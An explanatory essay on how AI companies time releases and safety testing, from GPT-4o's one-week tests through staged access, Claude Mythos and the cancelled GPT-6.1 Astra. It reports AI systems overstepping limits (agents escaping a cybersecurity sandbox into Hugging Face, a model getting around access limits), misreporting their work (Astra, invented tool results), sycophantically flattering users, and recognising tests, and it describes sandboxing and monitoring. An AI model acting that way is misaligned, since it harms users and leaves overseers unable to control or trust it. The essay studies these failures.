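OpenAI announced GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, one day before Google's annual developer conference, Google I/O. Two months later the Washington Post, in an article reprinted by the Sun Journal, reported that OpenAI had squeezed its most important safety tests into a single week. Fortune followed in October with interviews of current and former staff by Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024), in *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model*. OpenAI's own account is in its launch post, OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024), and in the later system card. Together they give this sequence for 2024:

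| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Early March | Outside red-teamers start on early versions | OpenAI |
| April | Testing staff and company leaders agree on a fallback plan | Sun Journal |
| Shortly before launch | Final tests of dangerous capabilities take seven to nine days | Sun Journal, Kahn and colleagues |
| May 8 | Date on the published risk scorecard | OpenAI |
| May 13 | Text and image features launch, with voice held back | OpenAI |
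| After the launch | Two independent organisations, METR and Apollo Research, test the model | OpenAI |
| Late June | Main period of outside red-teaming ends | OpenAI |
| August 8 | OpenAI publishes the system card | OpenAI |

The compressed tests were the first big trial of the Preparedness Framework, a set of safety rules OpenAI had adopted the previous winter. The framework allowed OpenAI to release a model only if its risk, with mitigations in place, was "medium" or lower in every category. Three people told the Post that the safety team had felt pressure to rush the tests to meet a launch date OpenAI's leaders had set. One complained that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe.

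The most useful account comes from a member of the team that ran the tests, who spoke to the Post anonymously on OpenAI's behalf. The staff member said a week was enough to complete the work but acknowledged that the timing was "squeezed" and that this was "not the best way to do it". The team had prepared for weeks by rehearsing the tests, booking human evaluators in several cities at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, and warning the company's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results, that it would have little time. OpenAI's fallback plan was to launch an earlier, already tested version of GPT-4o if the final one produced alarming results.

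The plan shows that OpenAI was more willing to change the model than the launch date. It also made rushing less dangerous, because the company could have launched on time without releasing a version that had failed testing. But OpenAI might still have released a version that should have failed, since reviewers short of time may miss a worrying result or assume it isn't serious.

Sources told Kahn and colleagues that OpenAI knew Google was about to show new AI features and chose May 13 to draw attention away from them. One source said that safety staff worked more than 20 hours a day and begged for more time. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, had sometimes delayed earlier launches for them but this time told them the date could not change. OpenAI replied that only its own safety and readiness processes determine when it releases a model.

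GPT-4o is one of the clearest cases in which a rival's plans appear to have shortened a safety test. OpenAI's own representative confirmed that the testing period was short. The account of the motive comes from unnamed sources, but the timing is consistent with it. OpenAI had no obvious reason other than Google's conference to launch on that particular Monday, when the voice features it demonstrated on stage were still months from finished.

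### OpenAI's defence, and what the lawsuits allege

OpenAI's spokesperson told the Post that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful. The company wrote in its voluntary *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) that more than 100 outside red-teamers had access to versions of GPT-4o "for several months before deployment".

The staff complaints and OpenAI's statement can both be true because the red-teaming and the week of tests were separate. Outside red-teamers mostly looked for new problems that speech might introduce. The tests compressed into a week measured dangerous capabilities. OpenAI had run some of these throughout training, but it could not do the final round until the model was nearly finished.

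The statement about "several months" describes the voice features well, since OpenAI released them later, but it is still generous for the text model, which went to free users in May. Red-teaming began about ten weeks before the text launch and continued for about six weeks after it. OpenAI reported more than 70 outside experts in May and did not report 100 until its August system card.

The system card came out 87 days after the launch. By then it could include work by METR, which found no significant increase over GPT-4 in the ability to carry out long tasks alone, and Apollo Research, which thought GPT-4o unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming against its developers. These results were reassuring but came too late to affect the decision to launch. OpenAI had published its scorecard in May as a short table of ratings, and outsiders had to wait until August for the evidence behind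 it.

A source told Kahn and colleagues that, after the launch, a safety researcher found that GPT-4o might deserve a "high" rating for persuasion, the ability to change people's views. Under OpenAI's rules, a "high" rating would have barred the release. OpenAI attributed the result to a flaw in the later tests and kept its rating of "medium". OpenAI's published evidence is mixed, which could explain the disagreement. GPT-4o's political articles and chats were no more persuasive overall than text by professional writers, but they did better in three of twelve comparisons, which put the model just over the line from "low" to "medium".

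Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. According to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*, the state alleges that OpenAI moved the launch forward to beat Google, that this made proper testing impossible, and that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time. The complaint also includes the one-week test and the word "squeezed", but the Post had already reported both, so the complaint is not independent confirmation. The allegation about Altman, which the state did not have to prove before filing, goes further than the press accounts, in which Murati delivered the refusal.

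Lawsuits over GPT-4o mostly concern people who were in distress. The shortened tests had little to do with such cases, since they covered cyberattacks, weapons, persuasion and the ability to act without human control. OpenAI told a court that GPT-4o had passed thorough mental health testing before release, according to 1001rss' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. The system card reported that some early testers had talked to the model as if they had a bond with it. One wrote, "This is our last day together." OpenAI said these cases appeared harmless and that it would study emotional reliance further. An extra month for the capability tests would probably not have revealed how GPT-4o affected a lonely user over six months.

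Kahn and colleagues describe a similar dispute over o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024. Some staff thought it was too inconsistent and not safe enough. Work on making its answers more helpful and safer, which normally ends before a launch, was still going on afterward. The sources said Altman wanted to impress investors during a funding round. Two members of the board's safety committee defended the release and praised its "rigorous evaluations". If the sources are right, competitive pressure can come from a company's investors even when no rival has a launch that week.

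### From months to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave testers from months to days. The newspaper's eight sources were OpenAI employees or outside testers, according to TechBriefly. Some testers had less than a week, and one source called the change "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. The sources blamed competition, and summaries of the report variously name Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek as competitors.

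The report also questioned what OpenAI was testing. A developer can look for the worst a model could do by fine-tuning a copy of it, or training it further, on specialised material such as dangerous biology. This requires custom data and outside experts. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* explains that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini, a newer model, included a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o but none for o3-mini itself.

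A former technical employee also objected to testing an intermediate version of a model, called a checkpoint, and then releasing a later one. This practice predated 2025, as ARC had tested GPT-4 the same way. OpenAI replied that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the models it released. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said that automation had made testing more efficient and that the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI added that no agreed standard required fine-tuning tests.

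METR, an outside tester, wrote that it had "relatively little time" to test o3, and less than it had spent on o1, according to TechTwisted's *AI Safety Concerns Rise as OpenAI's Testing Partner Reveals Limited Evaluation Time*.

The comparison between six months and a few days exaggerates the change. GPT-4's six months included research and repeated fixes, while the days in 2025 were the time individual testers had with a new model. OpenAI could also reuse tests it had to invent for GPT-4. But automation doesn't resolve the main complaint, which came from people doing the parts of testing that were hardest to automate. Faster scoring doesn't help an outside biologist who has only a few days to examine a model and report on it.

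### The sycophancy update of April 2025

Two weeks after the Financial Times report, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them when it should not have. It validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Users posted examples of it praising an absurd business idea and endorsing a decision to stop taking medication, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

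OpenAI published a detailed review on May 2. The company's reinforcement learning combines several scores, called reward signals, and for this update it had added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People often give a thumbs-up to an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believed that this signal and several other changes had together weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy, although each change had looked beneficial when tested alone.

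The automated evaluations looked good, and users who tried the update in the A/B test liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style. None explicitly reported sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk for some time, and OpenAI's launch process had no test for it. Managers had to choose between the favourable results and the unease of a few testers, and they decided to launch the update.

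OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The faulty model was in use for longer before the Sunday prompt change than after it.

The software developer Simon Willison (2025) wrote on the day of the review that the biggest mistake was letting the automated tests and the A/B test overrule the people who had tried the model by hand. The A/B test was especially misleading because it measured whether users liked the answers, and flattery raises a model's score on that measure. Testing the model on ten times as many users would only have made OpenAI more confident in it.

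More time would therefore not have helped much unless OpenAI had used it differently. The expert testers might have identified the problem if they had been given another two weeks to work out why the model felt off. OpenAI's review does not attribute the mistake to a deadline or a rival. The commercial pressure was more indirect, since a company that needs its users to keep coming back has a reason to train on their approval. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, describes OpenAI as under enormous pressure to justify its valuation while competing directly with Google.

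After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when A/B results were good. It planned to let volunteers try some updates early and said it would announce even subtle updates, because it had released this one with little explanation. These commitments would lengthen some launches. They also dealt with a weakness in the old process, which did not let a tester's sense that the model had become sycophantic block a release the way a test for dangerous content could.

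### Can faster testing be as good?

OpenAI has since developed a way to test a new model on ordinary conversations before release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Researchers take real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off just after a message from the user. The new model then writes the next reply. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and another model counts the known kinds to forecast how often they will occur after launch. The researchers later check the forecast by repeating the count on real conversations with the new model.

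Williams and colleagues, all at OpenAI, used about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5 in use between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, including hateful content, help with violent crime, made-up facts and encouragement of emotional dependence.

The simulation predicted the direction of changes in disallowed content more accurately than OpenAI's usual tests, which use difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In this category, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of the 13 cases (92%), while the difficult prompts did so in seven (54%), about what guessing would achieve.

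That comparison is somewhat unfair to the older method. Three of its six misses concerned extremist content, where the difficult prompts produced no violations from either model and so gave no prediction. Without those cases, the simulation was right nine times out of ten and the difficult prompts seven times out of ten. A test that gives no prediction is still a poor guide, but it is less misleading than one that gives a wrong prediction.

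The simulation also forecasts how often each fault will occur. The results for GPT-5.4 were uneven, as these five categories show. The figures are incidents per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing results from tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
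| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusions, mania or paranoia | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |

The simulation's first forecast almost exactly matched the real increase in false statements about tools, which more than tripled. Its largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but acts as though it had looked something up. The real rate was 21 times the forecast, whereas assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 would have been wrong by a factor of about three.

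Calculator hacking is a fairly minor fault, and the errors in the last two rows matter more. The simulation predicted that emotional reliance and reinforcement of delusions would both fall slightly, but both increased. These problems are similar to the harm that the sycophancy update caused, so the company could have repeated its April 2025 mistake if it had relied on these forecasts.

The researchers registered three hypotheses before examining the results, which prevented them from choosing their questions after seeing the answers. The most important was that the simulation would forecast GPT-5.4's rates more accurately than an assumption of no change. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better, so the data did not support the hypothesis (*p* = 0.66). Williams and colleagues point out that many rates had barely moved between the two models,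 which makes "no change" hard to beat. The simulation was closer for eight of the 11 rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

The second hypothesis was that the simulation would beat estimates based on the difficult prompts. It narrowly did in the final analysis (*p* = 0.047), but the researchers do not count this as confirmation because they had corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the outcomes. The third hypothesis was that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in more than about three in 100,000 conversations, and the audit found none.

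OpenAI registered its first set of forecasts on March 6, before GPT-5.4 came out. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered a second set on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The table shows the second set. Only the first set could have informed the launch, and it did not beat either alternative by a statistically significant margin.

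Many of the errors look fixable. The researchers separated the causes and found that the worst errors came from differences between the simulation and the real product, such as how tools behaved. If the simulation had matched the product perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI says it has since corrected the probable main cause.

The simulation also makes it harder for a model to recognise that it is being tested. When asked to sort conversations into tests and real use, GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of the traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. By this and two other measures, simulated conversations were much closer to real use than the traditional tests were. Spending an extra month on traditional tests would not make them harder to recognise.

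For common faults in ordinary chat, then, a fast test can already be more informative than a slow one, at least about whether things will get better or worse. The audit would also have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 introduced it, although this is only one fairly common behaviour and the researchers checked it in hindsight. The method needs more computing than staff time, so a company can speed it up by spending more on computing. It might well have caught the sycophancy update too, if someone had told the system to look for flattery or the audit had found it unprompted.

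Other work is harder to shorten. The simulation shows only the model's next reply, while emotional dependence develops over weeks. However, the researchers saw no meaningful improvement when they tried simulating several turns. The simulation also relies on what people asked the previous model, so it can miss how people will use a new ability. And a forecast is useful only if managers are willing to delay the launch when the forecast is bad, which is harder when a rival's event is the next day.

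Companies that already have many users can also test faster, because a newcomer has no old conversations to replay. Williams and colleagues tried replaying WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, instead. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data, but they were still right about which of two models behaved better 64% of the time. That is accurate enough for an outside auditor to get a rough idea of a model's behavior without the developer's records.

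Simulated conversations are still unlikely to reveal very rare disasters. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have about a 10% chance of including it. Among 1.2 billion weekly users with one conversation each, it would happen about 120 times a week. A company will probably discover such a rare fault only after release, and the harm it does before then depends on how many people have access.

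## Staged access and withheld models

Letting fewer people use a model at first can limit the harm from faults the company has not found. A staged deployment usually starts with the company's own staff, then expands to selected outsiders, paying users and finally everyone.

Staged release helps most with faults that take time to recognise. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, giving the new model to only 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users would reduce the number of failures in the first week from about 120 to about one. This would prevent nearly all the harm if OpenAI needed that week to notice the problem and withdraw the model, but the size of the release would hardly matter if OpenAI could withdraw the model immediately after the first case.

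A small release can also give false reassurance. In this example, there is a 30% chance that the failure would not occur in the first week, and OpenAI would then open the model to everyone without having seen the failure. Even a common fault can reach all users if the company measures the wrong thing, as happened with the sycophantic update to GPT-4o.

### What each group of users reveals

The real work staff do with a new model is longer and less predictable than most tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the company's limited internal use of a model built to work alone for long periods. Earlier models had stopped at obstacles, but this one often kept trying and sometimes got around the limits OpenAI had set on its access. The company's tests had not caught the problem.

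OpenAI suspended access, turned the failures into new tests, and added a monitor that follows an entire task and can interrupt it. When it replayed some of the earlier tasks, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor, so it restored limited access. A company loses little by prolonging this stage compared with later ones, because it has not yet promised customers anything.

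Trusted testers outside the company have skills and computer systems that its staff lack. If they find a reliable jailbreak or an unexpected ability, the company can stop before releasing the model more widely. A government can also delay a wider release at this stage. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 Sol to administration-approved partners, about 20 customers in all, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). OpenAI agreed, but said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".

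Paying users come next, partly because companies can sell early access. Their use shows how often the filters interrupt ordinary work and how much computing power the model will need. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, customers who paid by usage got full access at once. For reasons of capacity rather than safety, subscribers were to have it for two weeks at no extra cost and then pay by usage until Anthropic could put it back in their plans.

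A public release reaches children, people in distress and people who use the chatbot in ways no tester imagined. It also produces enough conversations to expose rare faults. A company that runs the model on its own servers can still withdraw it after public release, but by then many people may depend on it.

A company that waits gives up revenue from the next group of users and whatever it would have learned from them. It may also lose existing customers. If a delay led 1% of ChatGPT's 100 million paying users to cancel a $20-a-month plan and move to a rival, OpenAI would lose about $240 million a year in revenue.

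### OpenAI's three stages and four layers

A model can harm outsiders even if no customer has used it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models (Digital Trends, *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*). OpenAI later tightened its procedures and described them in *Managing frontier AI risk* on November 18, 2026.

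The procedure has three stages. In the research stage, OpenAI trains and tests a model inside sandboxes, which are closed computing environments. In internal deployment, employees use it for practical work, and in external deployment it becomes available more broadly. Each move to the next stage requires a safety review. The company's Safety Advisory Group may examine the decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee it.

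OpenAI also organises its protections into four layers, so that one can fail without causing a disaster. The layers are alignment, which means getting the model to behave as intended; monitoring of the model's reasoning and actions; sandboxing and other security measures, which restrict what the model can reach; and system-level controls in the surrounding software.

During training, OpenAI cannot yet rely on a model's alignment, so it depends on sandboxing and monitoring. It now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access, and it has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the containment. An assistant under such tight restrictions would be of little use to most users, so after release OpenAI has to rely more on alignment and system-level controls. The same model can therefore be safe enough for one stage but not for the next.

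OpenAI acknowledges that these requirements slow its releases. However, the company still largely controls the reviews, and external deployment counts as a single stage whether the model goes to 20 customers or a billion people.

GPT-6 Astra was an early test of the stricter approach. OpenAI slowed work on it in early August because of its hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On August 18 the company said it was pausing some model work. Ten days later it restarted a large training run but was still holding back some smaller ones.

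OpenAI then announced on September 1 that it would release Astra soon but limit its most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Astra was the first model OpenAI planned to release that met the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which means it can find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own. OpenAI released the model to the public that month, after delaying the whole product for a few weeks, and withheld only the most dangerous part for longer.

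### GPT-2 and the first Claude

OpenAI tried a staged release as early as 2019 with GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs. The company worried that people would use the model for phishing emails and other abuse, so it released a small version in February and larger ones over the following months, watching for misuse after each. It released the full model that November. In a comment to the US government, OpenAI (2024) wrote that it did so because it had seen no significant misuse.

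Unlike in the staged releases companies use now, anyone could download each version of GPT-2, so OpenAI could not have taken a version back. It also could not stop others from building equivalent models. In August 2019 Wired reported that two recent graduates had recreated the full-size model and published it, more than two months before OpenAI released its own.

When OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, it kept the model on its own servers and sold access through an API. It said that sales would help pay for its research and that the API would let it respond to misuse and widen access gradually. Because the decision served both safety and revenue, outsiders could not easily tell which had mattered more.

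Anthropic's decision about the first Claude is easier to interpret because it went against the company's commercial interest. Anthropic trained Claude in the spring of 2022 but did not release it until March 2023, more than three months after ChatGPT. In a statement on AI safety that month, the company said it had chosen to use the model for safety research first, and had begun to deploy it once Claude was less far ahead of publicly available models.

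Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner argued in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that this delay was a costly signal, meaning an action that would be too expensive for someone who did not mean it. Any company can say it cares about safety, but Anthropic had given up revenue and perhaps the chance to launch the first mass-market chatbot. Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time, and the report compared ChatGPT's launch unfavorably with Anthropic's restraint.

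There is little sign that the delay changed rivals' behavior. The three researchers thought the signal had gone largely unnoticed because Anthropic had explained the delay in the middle of a long document. OpenAI's leaders reportedly hurried to release ChatGPT because they had heard that Anthropic was preparing a chatbot. Rivals cannot follow a company's example of restraint if they do not know about it, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company is holding back a finished model or about to launch it.

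Anthropic's chief executive still thinks restraint can spread. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top" that works largely through hiring. When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible for practices that recruits can see and rivals can easily adopt, but less convincing for a delayed launch, because a rival can use the delay to take customers. Amodei also concedes that the method works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

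### Claude Mythos Preview, from 50 organisations to everyone

Anthropic held back a model much more publicly in April 2026. Claude Mythos Preview was so good at finding software flaws that the company gave it only to organisations that build or maintain important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The partners included Google and Microsoft, whose own chatbots compete with Claude. They paid $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, although Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free usage, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*.

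Project Glasswing aimed to let defenders repair their software before attackers had a comparable model. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June 2. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this strength within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies might release them without safeguards against misuse. That estimate was, if anything, too long for OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival, which announced Astra's "critical" rating about five months after Glasswing began.

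Anthropic had said in April that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview itself generally available. It planned to test new safeguards on an upcoming, less dangerous Opus model first, and eventually use them for models as strong as Mythos. Willison, who was not one of the trusted partners, quoted the plan on his blog and wrote that he could accept it. He found the security risks credible and thought the extra time for defenders was a reasonable trade-off.

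| Date in 2026 | Who had access |
|---|---|
| Early April | About 50 organisations, to Mythos Preview |
| June 2 | Anthropic begins adding about 150 more, in over 15 countries |
| June 9 | The public, to Fable 5; Glasswing partners, to Mythos 5 |
| June 12 | Nobody, after the US government imposes export controls |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores access |

The June 9 step came only a week after Anthropic wrote that general release would need highly robust safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. It then announced that its safeguards were "now robust enough". The company was also preparing to go public, so a reader could reasonably suspect that it had lowered its standard to fit the schedule.

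A more charitable explanation is that Anthropic settled for solving an easier problem. In the June 2 post, Anthropic said the difficulty was making safeguards both strong and precise. Fable 5's filters gave up precision by sending most biology questions, and a good deal of security work, to a weaker model. Strong filters are much easier to build if they are allowed to block too much, and Anthropic could plausibly have built them by June. Early tests were encouraging but incomplete. Outsiders who spent over 1,000 hours attacking the filters for rewards found no universal jailbreak, but Anthropic disclosed that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had made progress toward one in a brief first look.

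### Fewer restrictions for verified users

Filters this broad affect professionals most, and verified access is meant to restore the uses they lose. A company checks who a user is and what their work involves, then removes the filters that block that work. For example, Glasswing partners who moved to Mythos 5 used it without the cybersecurity filters. Anthropic planned a separate programme to give selected biologists a version without the biology and chemistry filters but with the cybersecurity filters still on.

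Verifying customers lets a company make sales that a filter would otherwise block. But each customer takes effort to verify, and a stolen account or a dishonest employee can defeat the process. New Glasswing members had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before they could use the model.

The larger problem is scale, since Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need the most advanced security tools. As of June, it had admitted or invited about 200 organisations, at most 0.2% of that number. It chose those whose software the most people depend on. For most of them, a successful attack would probably affect over 100 million people. This order is sensible, but it leaves small firms and independent researchers with the filtered version for longest.

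### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

A company can also finish a model and decide not to release it. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The Wall Street Journal had broken the news earlier that day. The model was meant for ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and was supposed to handle complex tasks with less help.

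In internal tests, GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessor at finishing such tasks, but also more likely to go beyond what the user had authorised. It carried on without asking permission, sometimes tried to use outside tools or services when this could be unsafe, and did not always report accurately what it had done. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model scored worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which OpenAI did not identify.

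The two faults are worse together. If an agent oversteps its instructions but says so, the user can undo the damage and give clearer instructions next time. If it also gives a false account of its work, the user may never find out that it overstepped.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off" (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In this case, the trade-off was between safety and persistence. OpenAI had been trying to fix "model laziness", its term for a model giving up before a task is complete. According to Digital Trends, Jain thinks it is still difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles.

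If a user asks an agent to update a spreadsheet and the file is locked, a less persistent agent may stop there. A more persistent one may look for an unlocked copy, which could be what the user wanted, or it may use a colleague's password. The agent has to judge which obstacles are accidental and which are limits that someone set on purpose. Training that mainly rewards finished tasks will tend to teach it to get past both.

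The news that OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra came a day before its annual developer conference, so the company lost an obvious chance to show off the model. But it already had a strong model on sale. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) noted that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two companion models, Sol and Luna, the week before the news. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o, it had only kept an earlier version in reserve, but this time customers were already using the earlier model.

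OpenAI said it would investigate what had gone wrong and keep refining the underlying model. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, less than ten weeks after the cancellation, so customers due an upgrade in October waited at most two months.

### Anthropic's pause on new releases

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models. According to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, the pause covered some of the company's models and would last until its systems for detecting and preventing misuse reached a higher standard. Fable 5.2 had already been released to the public earlier that month.

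Amodei announced in the same essay that Anthropic had also put off the first phase of training for its next model from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff* that the company was using the time to move more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work and to make its models harder to steal. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the training delay. He called six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

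The pause on releases is open-ended, so it could cost more than the training delay. Amodei wrote of "costly delays" in launching models both inside the company and commercially, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic had already raised money by selling shares to the public less than two weeks earlier, so it had many new shareholders who might object.

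The pause seems inconsistent with a decision Anthropic made in February. The company had committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their abilities outran its ability to control them, and Axios reports that it withdrew this commitment in an update to its safety policy. By November it was prepared to hold models back voluntarily, but a voluntary pause leaves it free to resume whenever a rival gets too far ahead.

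### Caution, publicity, capacity or low cost

*Behold Mythos!*, an account of the June launch, mentions observers who saw Anthropic's emphasis on safety as a form of advertising, meant to persuade the market that the company had the most powerful technology. The article itself calls it reasonable to give the full model to a few users and a filtered one to everyone else.

The advertising theory fits Mythos Preview better than the other cases, because the hacking skill that makes the model dangerous also makes it impressive. But the partners found thousands of serious flaws, so Anthropic was not inventing the danger. The publicity also hurt Anthropic. David Sacks, an investor who co-leads President Trump's council of technology advisers, complained that Amodei had come to Washington and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon". Some of Trump's allies blamed Anthropic for the closer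 government scrutiny that followed, and in June customers lost access to Fable 5 for more than two weeks because of export controls.

GPT-6.1 Astra was a much poorer advertisement, because few customers want an assistant that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did. But this also makes the cancellation weaker evidence that OpenAI made a sacrifice than it first appears. OpenAI would have had a commercial reason to fix those faults even if it cared nothing for safety, and so would a monopolist.

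Limited computing capacity probably played some part in the Mythos case. Mythos Preview cost two and a half times as much per token as Mythos 5, and Anthropic openly restricted Fable 5 on subscription plans because it was short of capacity. But a company that lacked only computing power would have raised the price or opened a waiting list. It would have had no reason to select customers by how many people depended on their software, or to block biology questions from paying customers.

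It is harder to say how far these decisions set companies back, because that depends on what their rivals were doing. OpenAI paused some of its work in August, only days after Anthropic insisted that its own safety measures were strong enough for it to carry on, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI therefore risked falling behind, although it limited that risk by restarting the main training run within days.

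By late September the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic had both called for slower development, and OpenAI could cancel GPT-6.1 Astra with less fear that Anthropic would pull ahead. Both companies still released new models in November, shortly before Anthropic announced its pause. A company loses least by pausing just after a launch, when its newest model is still competitive, and loses more as rivals release better ones.

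The lengths of the delays give a rough idea of how much patience companies can afford.

| What the company held back | Length of the wait |
|---|---|
| Full version of GPT-2, 2019 | About nine months |
| First version of Claude, 2022–23 | Most of a year |
| Public access to a Mythos-class model, 2026 | About two months |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | About a month after OpenAI announced the slowdown |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Two months at most, until its successor |

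Five cases are too few to establish a trend, and competition is not the only possible reason for the shorter waits. OpenAI could not recall GPT-2 once people had downloaded it, but it can change or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, so it needs less certainty before release. Companies also have better filters now. However, the models withheld in 2026 were far more dangerous, and two months was a large part of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI.

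## Protecting minors and users in distress

Even after a careful staged release, ordinary chatbot conversations can harm a small share of a very large user base. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week, according to KTNV's *OpenAI says ChatGPT can now better respond to conversations about self-harm*. At 1.2 billion weekly users, that would be 1.8 million people. OpenAI also found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, Khaleej Times reports.

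Companies protect minors and users in distress by making the chatbot behave differently toward them, or by involving someone else, such as a parent or a crisis counsellor. Both approaches require the system to first identify who needs protection.

### Recognising a minor

In August 2025, anyone could open a ChatGPT account by entering a birth date that made them at least 13, and OpenAI did not verify the date. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave alarming advice on drugs, eating disorders to researchers* describes a test from that month in which researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a watchdog group, posed as vulnerable teenagers. They judged more than half of ChatGPT's 1,200 replies dangerous.

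OpenAI introduced age prediction in January 2026. A model estimates a user's age from how old the account is, what times of day it is active, how the person uses it, what they talk about and the age they gave. If the estimate is under 18, ChatGPT switches to a teen mode with stricter rules and settings. Adults put in teen mode by mistake can leave it by verifying their age with an outside identity service.

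An age-prediction model can do harm both by missing minors and by wrongly restricting adults. Suppose that minors hold 50,000 of 1,000,000 accounts registered as belonging to adults, and that the model catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 2% of the adults. It would move 40,000 minors and 19,000 adults into teen mode and miss 10,000 minors. Nearly a third of the people it restricted would be adults, who would have to prove their age or use a chatbot meant for teenagers. A company that fears losing those adults has a reason to wait for strong evidence before it moves an account.

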